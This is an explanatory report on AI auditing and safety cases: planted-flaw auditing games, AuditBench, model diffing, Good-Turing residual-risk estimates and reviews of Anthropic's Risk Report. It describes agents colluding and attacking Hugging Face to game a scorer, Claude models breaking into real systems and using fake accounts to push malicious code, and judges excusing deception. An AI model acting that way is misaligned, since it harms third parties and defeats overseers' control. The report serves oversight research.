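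### Planting flaws to test the auditors

Anthropic suggests an easy way to check that an audit can find anything: try draft seeds on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. If even those models behave well, the scenario may not tempt models to misbehave.

A more demanding check uses a model with a planted flaw as a positive control. Anthropic ran a blind "auditing game" with such a model in 2025. Its researchers taught the model about errors in reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. One fictional error was a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others that its training had never rewarded, so it had apparently acquired a general aim of scoring well with the grader.

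Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. Three found the hidden objective, using evidence from the model's internal activity, its behaviour and its training data. The fourth team, which could only query the model and read its answers, did not find the objective.

Three of the four teams succeeded, but with so few teams the true detection rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99% (a 95% confidence interval). It's also unclear how much of the fourth team's failure was due to its limited access, since no other team worked under the same restriction.

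Auditors need to be tested on many kinds of flaw to show which kinds they tend to miss. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as sycophantic deference, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty. Auditors can't find these behaviours just by asking, because the models don't disclose them. Sheshadri and colleagues also built an auditing agent with interchangeable tools, so they can compare how much each tool helps the same agent.

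People who read only transcripts may miss one kind of flaw. Chat systems often discard very improbable words before choosing the next one, so a planted behaviour can affect a model's probabilities without appearing in its answers. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a way to reveal such words by comparing the altered model's word scores with those of a reference model and amplifying the differences. A second method is to look for the main direction in which further training changed the model's weights. The paper tests both methods on *AuditBench*. An outsider would need a suitable reference model and access to the word scores or the weights, which developers don't always provide.

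Somebody had to think of each planted flaw. Success on these flaws can therefore show that auditors find flaws unknown to them, but not that they would recognise one nobody had imagined, however many models are tested.

The behaviour an auditor draws out of a model can also depend on the materials the auditor is given. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri's auditor different materials, including real code and transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour, and looked for changes in the target's scores for harmful compliance, reward hacking and sycophancy. If two companies give their auditors different background material, the difference between their models' scores may come from that material.

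### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well they exploit software flaws, and intended to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared service. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and this break-in brought the agents' group behaviour to public attention.

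Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because an estimated 30% to 40% of the test's targets could not be exploited in the required way. They looked for ways to cheat the scorer and began to pool their results. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would be useful to the group. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

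An audit with one auditor and one target would be very unlikely to reveal this. Collusion between agents was already a known idea, and Petri's new seeds had included it since January. But one auditor playing all the other parts can't realistically stand in for 1,200 agents working for days. Several researchers also told METR that the models involved had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May. If someone had grouped these early oddities and asked what a larger number of agents might do with such a board, OpenAI might have had a warning. That is easy to say in hindsight, and to judge how likely it was, one would need to know how many other oddities its staff were seeing at the time.

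METR's investigation was an open-ended audit that started from a known incident. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These were good for studying the attack but poor for finding out what else the agents were doing. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, some of which were already in the first set. METR thinks the final collection covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on that board.

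The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens each, far too long for three people to read, so METR relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators found that these agents made errors and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

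### When the auditor sees what the target sees

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. GPT-5.6 Sol did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive. A second agent that METR had review the case suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

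About 5% of the attackers were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw no specific sign that the analysis agents were lying but could not rule it out. The case supports the objection that auditor models share the blind spots of the models they test. SiliconANGLE reported a similar weakness in Petri, whose judges often share an underlying model with the target and may inherit its biases.

Using several judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each miss 20% of the transcripts in which something is wrong. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of these transcripts. But if half of each judge's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three will miss about 10%. Petri 2.0 used judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which should reduce the overlap. It is uncertain by how much, because all three companies train their models on a lot of similar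 text.

Comparing the judges' scores with human ratings is a better check, but it is slow. The researchers who had target models criticise the auditor's drafts also compared Petri's judge with human ratings of stated test awareness, and as a result changed the judge to score one scale at a time. This makes their awareness figures more credible, but a judge that rates awareness accurately could still excuse a deceptive act, as METR's analysis agents did.

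The objection weakens clean results much more than discoveries. If an automated audit produces a transcript of an agent lying about its work, a person can read it, and the finding no longer depends on the judge. If the audit finds nothing unusual, nobody may think to read any of the transcripts. A sensible human reviewer would therefore read some of the transcripts that the judge rated ordinary as well as the worst ones.

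### What outside auditors gain from access

Deeper access gives auditors evidence they can't get from a model's answers. OpenAI has let several outside organisations read its models' reasoning, and says this helped them identify scheming and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) that they might otherwise have missed. METR could trace messages to the agents that wrote them and read their reasons for joining the attack, which public logs of the break-in would not have shown. Talking with nine OpenAI researchers helped METR understand the data, and its requests led to better data.

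The same access makes outsiders dependent on the company. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had over 100. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. It also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions and says the redactions removed nothing important to them, except where it notes otherwise. Readers have to take some of this on trust, but they would have known far less if METR had not had access.

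Anthropic handed development of its tool Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to try to make it more independent. Meridian Labs now works on Petri with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute, according to its *Inspect Petri*. This helps outsiders who want to run their own audits, but it doesn't give them access to unreleased models or let them see what happens inside a company.

OpenAI began a more ambitious arrangement in November 2026, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication, the areas where an auditor's independence is most likely to suffer.

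Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work on site to examine how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Outsiders with only the finished model can report failures they happen to find, but they would need to read the company's tests to see which kinds of failure those tests don't cover.

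## What discovered failures add to a safety argument

A developer who learns of a failure will normally fix it, which changes what the failure can be used as evidence for. Suppose an auditor finds 50 queries that state a child's weight in stones and get a wrong dose from the pharmacy's chatbot. The developer trains the model on them until it answers all 50 correctly. Rerunning them is still a useful regression check, but a pass is poor evidence about any other query, because the model was trained on these 50.

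### Repairing an instance or its cause

The developer may have repaired only the instance (those 50 queries and close copies of them) and left the cause, which may be that the model doesn't convert old-fashioned units before it calculates. To check, the auditor needs held-out variants, which are new cases that share the suspected cause and that the developer hasn't seen. Ideally she writes them before the fix, gives the developer a random half and keeps the rest. The cases she keeps should include some close to the original failure and some further away. The failure rates in this table are invented.

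| Queries | Before the fix | After training on the 50 queries | After adding a unit converter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| New ones with weights in stones | 100% | 35% | 1% |
| Liquid medicine measured in teaspoons | 30% | 30% | 2% |
| Weights in kilograms | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Both fixes look perfect on the original queries, but only the converter deals with the cause. The extra training also made the model slightly worse at kilograms, and the auditor would need more than 4,000 queries per version for an 80% chance of detecting that decline.

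Held-out variants also become less reliable as tests when they are reused. If the auditor reports the 35% and the developer keeps adjusting the fix until the figure reaches zero, the developer has indirectly trained on her private queries, even if nobody at the company ever read them. She then needs new queries.

Anthropic's honeypot experiment was a repair of this limited kind, since it nearly eliminated misbehaviour on one test but did not change the results of the separate audits. A more public example came in July 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during three cybersecurity tests. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Correcting the configuration would prevent those incidents from recurring.

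Fixing the misconfiguration would not have prevented the next incident. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The test served as an unplanned held-out variant because similar conduct occurred without the misconfiguration.

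Anthropic's diagnosis became broader over time. According to a critic cited in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later backed away from that claim. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. If that is right, the same faults in the models should also appear in work unrelated to cybersecurity, and retests should cover such work.

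Even a good result on new variants can be ambiguous. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

### Estimating what remains undiscovered

Residual risk is the risk from failures that remain undiscovered when testing stops. The failures already found give some information about it. The tester has probably seen most of what commonly goes wrong if the last 30 failures were all of familiar kinds, but not if every second failure is still of a new kind.

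The Good–Turing estimate makes this precise. Alan Turing devised it during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a tester has observed *n* failures, and *f*₁ is the number of kinds she has seen exactly once, then

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ *f*₁ / *n*.

Suppose the pharmacy replays 20,000 recent conversations and finds 50 failures. In 18 the chatbot disclosed private information, in 14 it misstated a maximum dose, in nine it relied on an outdated leaflet, and in four it missed a drug interaction. The other five were each of a kind that appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a kind nobody has seen is therefore 5/50, or about 10%.

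The formula works because the next failure is in much the same position as one removed from the record of 50. A removed failure would be new to someone who had seen only the other 49 if it were one of the five one-offs, but not if it were any of the others.

Dividing the five one-offs by the 20,000 conversations instead gives the chance that the next conversation reveals a new kind of failure, which is one in 4,000. If the chatbot handles 2,000 conversations a day, the pharmacy can expect a new kind within about two days of release. The 10% estimate is rough because it rests on only five one-offs, and the true figure could plausibly be anything from 2% to 18%. It also doesn't show how many kinds of failure remain or how serious they are, so the missing 10% might be one common nuisance or a hundred rare faults, including one that could kill a child.

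Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies this reasoning to fuzzing, a form of software testing in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a piece of software. Böhme compares the tester to a biologist who samples a forest and wants to know how many species she has missed. A "species" can be a bug or a branch of the code that an input reaches. If, after ten million random inputs, 20 branches have each been reached exactly once, the chance that the next input reaches a new branch is about two in a million. This estimate is useful even when the run has found no bugs, because the chance of finding one on the next input should be no higher than that, provided that any bug would show up as a new species.

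The estimate assumes that every input comes from the same distribution, and most modern fuzzers break that assumption. They keep the inputs that reached new code and make variations of them, so the chance of finding a given bug rises as the run goes on. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) showed in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the ordinary estimates are well below the true risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who relied on them might have to test for orders of magnitude longer to bring the risk down to the estimated level.

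A guided search of a language model can go wrong in a similar way. If an investigator model keeps exploiting one fault, it finds hardly any failures that appear only once, and the estimate drops towards zero because the search has stopped exploring. Replayed conversations are a much better basis for the estimate than red-team results. Fixing the model also invalidates the counts, since they describe the old version.

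Defining a "kind" of failure is also difficult with language models. A program can identify a branch of code automatically, but people have to decide whether two bad answers are the same failure. If the pharmacy sorts its 50 failures into "privacy" and "medicine", no kind occurs only once and the estimate is zero. If it sorts them by drug, 20 kinds might occur only once, and the estimate would be 40%. The grouping rule therefore has to be set before anyone counts, and preferably a second person should apply it independently.

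*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic checked for incidents it had missed. The company had found the July incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but that scan left out some transcripts of tests with internet access. It came across these in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, first flagging 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access and then having Claude review them. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

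The search found the four known incidents again, which serves as a small positive control. A search that catches four out of four could still miss up to 53% of such incidents, at 95% confidence. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The search is good evidence against a large number of similar break-ins, but much weaker evidence about misconduct that leaves no trace of internet access, because the first pass would have discarded such cases.

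### Which evidence supports which claim

The safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, dates formally from 1965 in the British nuclear industry, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A short one for the pharmacy's chatbot might contain these claims:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The new version refuses plainly harmful requests at least as often as the old one | Benchmark scores, with the same items and scorer for both |
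| The developer has repaired the causes of the known dosing errors | Guided search, then held-out variants |
| Fewer than one ordinary conversation in 1,000 contains any wrong dose | Replayed use |
| Fewer than one conversation in 10,000 in real branches contains a dangerous dose | Staged release |
| Pharmacists stop nine out of ten dangerous doses before a customer leaves | Monitoring, tested with planted errors |

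The staged release could cover five branches, each with 200 conversations a day. After 30 days without a dangerous dose, the pharmacy would have 30,000 clean trials, just enough to support the fourth claim by the rule of three. Together with the last claim, this suggests that a dangerous dose reaches fewer than one customer in 100,000.

That multiplication is valid only if pharmacists are as good at catching the chatbot's dangerous errors as they are at catching the planted ones. An outdated dose that was correct two years ago may fool both the chatbot and the pharmacist. The planted errors should therefore resemble mistakes the chatbot really makes, and the best source of these is the failures that auditors have already found. Even when those failures are no longer useful for testing the model, they can be used to test the people and programs that monitor it.

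Feakins and colleagues think that most safety cases for advanced AI rely too much on tests at the end of development. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they survive test flights. An AI developer could likewise change the training data to limit dangerous knowledge, and record why. They also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

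The comparison with aircraft is a fair criticism but harder to act on. Engineers can calculate the load on a wing before anyone builds it, but nobody can yet calculate from a training plan how a language model will behave. Developers will therefore depend on testing more than aircraft makers do.

### Anthropic's argument and METR's review

*Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* describes an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as the first example of a developer making something like a safety case for a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, is far more elaborate. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Others concern misalignment that nobody has found, the safeguards that would limit its harm,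 and whether Anthropic has considered the right threats.

Discovered failures bear most directly on the claim about known misalignment, while the claims about unknown misalignment need other evidence. Anthropic rates severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour as "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, based on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, an examination of the actual training, and an alignment assessment. Each line alone supports a rating of only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak lines of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. A model that recognised tests and hid its aims could undermine more than one of them, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of the argument that it may have underestimated the model's awareness of being evaluated.

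Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier relevant to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its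 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Still, their reasoning matters more than their verdict. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do enough damage, the safety argument no longer holds once a more capable model arrives, however many failures the developer has found and fixed.

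This margin appears to be shrinking. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had more access for this work, but readers saw less of the evidence. METR discloses in the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

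### What official guidance asks for

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) goes well beyond benchmark scores. Its safety chapter commits providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluating each model with a range of methods throughout its life and continually checking that safeguards work. They must use state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk.

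The code also addresses the ways a test can make a model look safer than it is. An appendix quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) requires evaluators to minimise deception by the model and to try hard enough to bring out what it can do. Their effort has to match the abilities of likely attackers and the model's expected use, which may mean giving the model tools, more computing time or further training. Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it counts as "similarly safe" or the company can't find a qualified evaluator, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies should use what they learn after release to update their estimates of how likely and how severe each risk is.

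Signing the code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission could not enforce the underlying rules until 2 August 2026, so there is little experience of what it will accept.

American guidance is narrower. In its January draft on automated benchmarks, also voluntary, NIST asks evaluators to define their objective before they choose a benchmark, then covers how to run the test and analyse and report the results. NIST left other kinds of evaluation to later documents and asked the public when benchmarks are more or less useful than the alternatives. In November it opened one of those later documents for comment until 22 February, a draft on uplift, the extra ability that people gain from an AI system (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven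 Uplift*, 2026). The international guide from NAAIMES (2026) also leaves out red teaming, and refers readers elsewhere for the special difficulties of testing agents.

### What role benchmarks should keep

Some researchers want to improve the benchmarks. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers define what they are measuring, prepare for contamination, analyse the model's errors and justify the test's validity. The best argument for improving benchmarks is that a shared benchmark is one of the few kinds of evidence outsiders can compare across companies. One developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed valued benchmarks as a way to hold companies accountable without influence from the companies' own model development.

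The main difficulty is upkeep. The language of hate speech changes, for example, so an old test gradually stops measuring it. Li and colleagues point out that software has version numbers and withdrawal notices, while benchmarks have no established way to signal that they are out of date. Reformers also disagree about secrecy. A NIST programme described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* tests models on data they can't have seen, but Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, argue that open-source evaluations can be updated more often and compared more easily. Even with regular upkeep, a benchmark of a few thousand items is too small to reliably find very rare failures.

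Others would keep the benchmarks and restrict the claims. A company would report that its model refused 490 of 500 harmful single-message requests in English, according to a named scorer, instead of calling the model "98% safe". Companies could start doing this tomorrow at almost no expense, and it wouldn't affect screening and regression checks, which benchmarks do well. But a hospital or a small business that can't afford a red team still has to decide whether to use the product, and such a limited claim gives it little help. Many readers will probably treat the result as a 98% safety rating anyway.

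The third position relies instead on other evidence and on limits on what a model may do. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that tests just before release come too late for some risks, because by then thieves could already have stolen the model, and staff or the model itself could have misused its abilities inside the company. It recommends earlier tests, internal monitoring and more disclosure. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favours periodic assessments of a whole company over assessments of one model at release. The strongest argument is for limits on deployment, such as requiring a person to approve every payment an agent makes, because they can reduce the harm from failures nobody has thought of.

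These limits also make a product slower and less useful, so companies have a reason to loosen them. Mowshowitz relays the criticism that Anthropic's current safety policy drops its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility and cites the delayed release of Mythos as a costly step it took for safety. Much of the alternative evidence is also private. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark, but only Anthropic and the reviewers it admits can check the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment.
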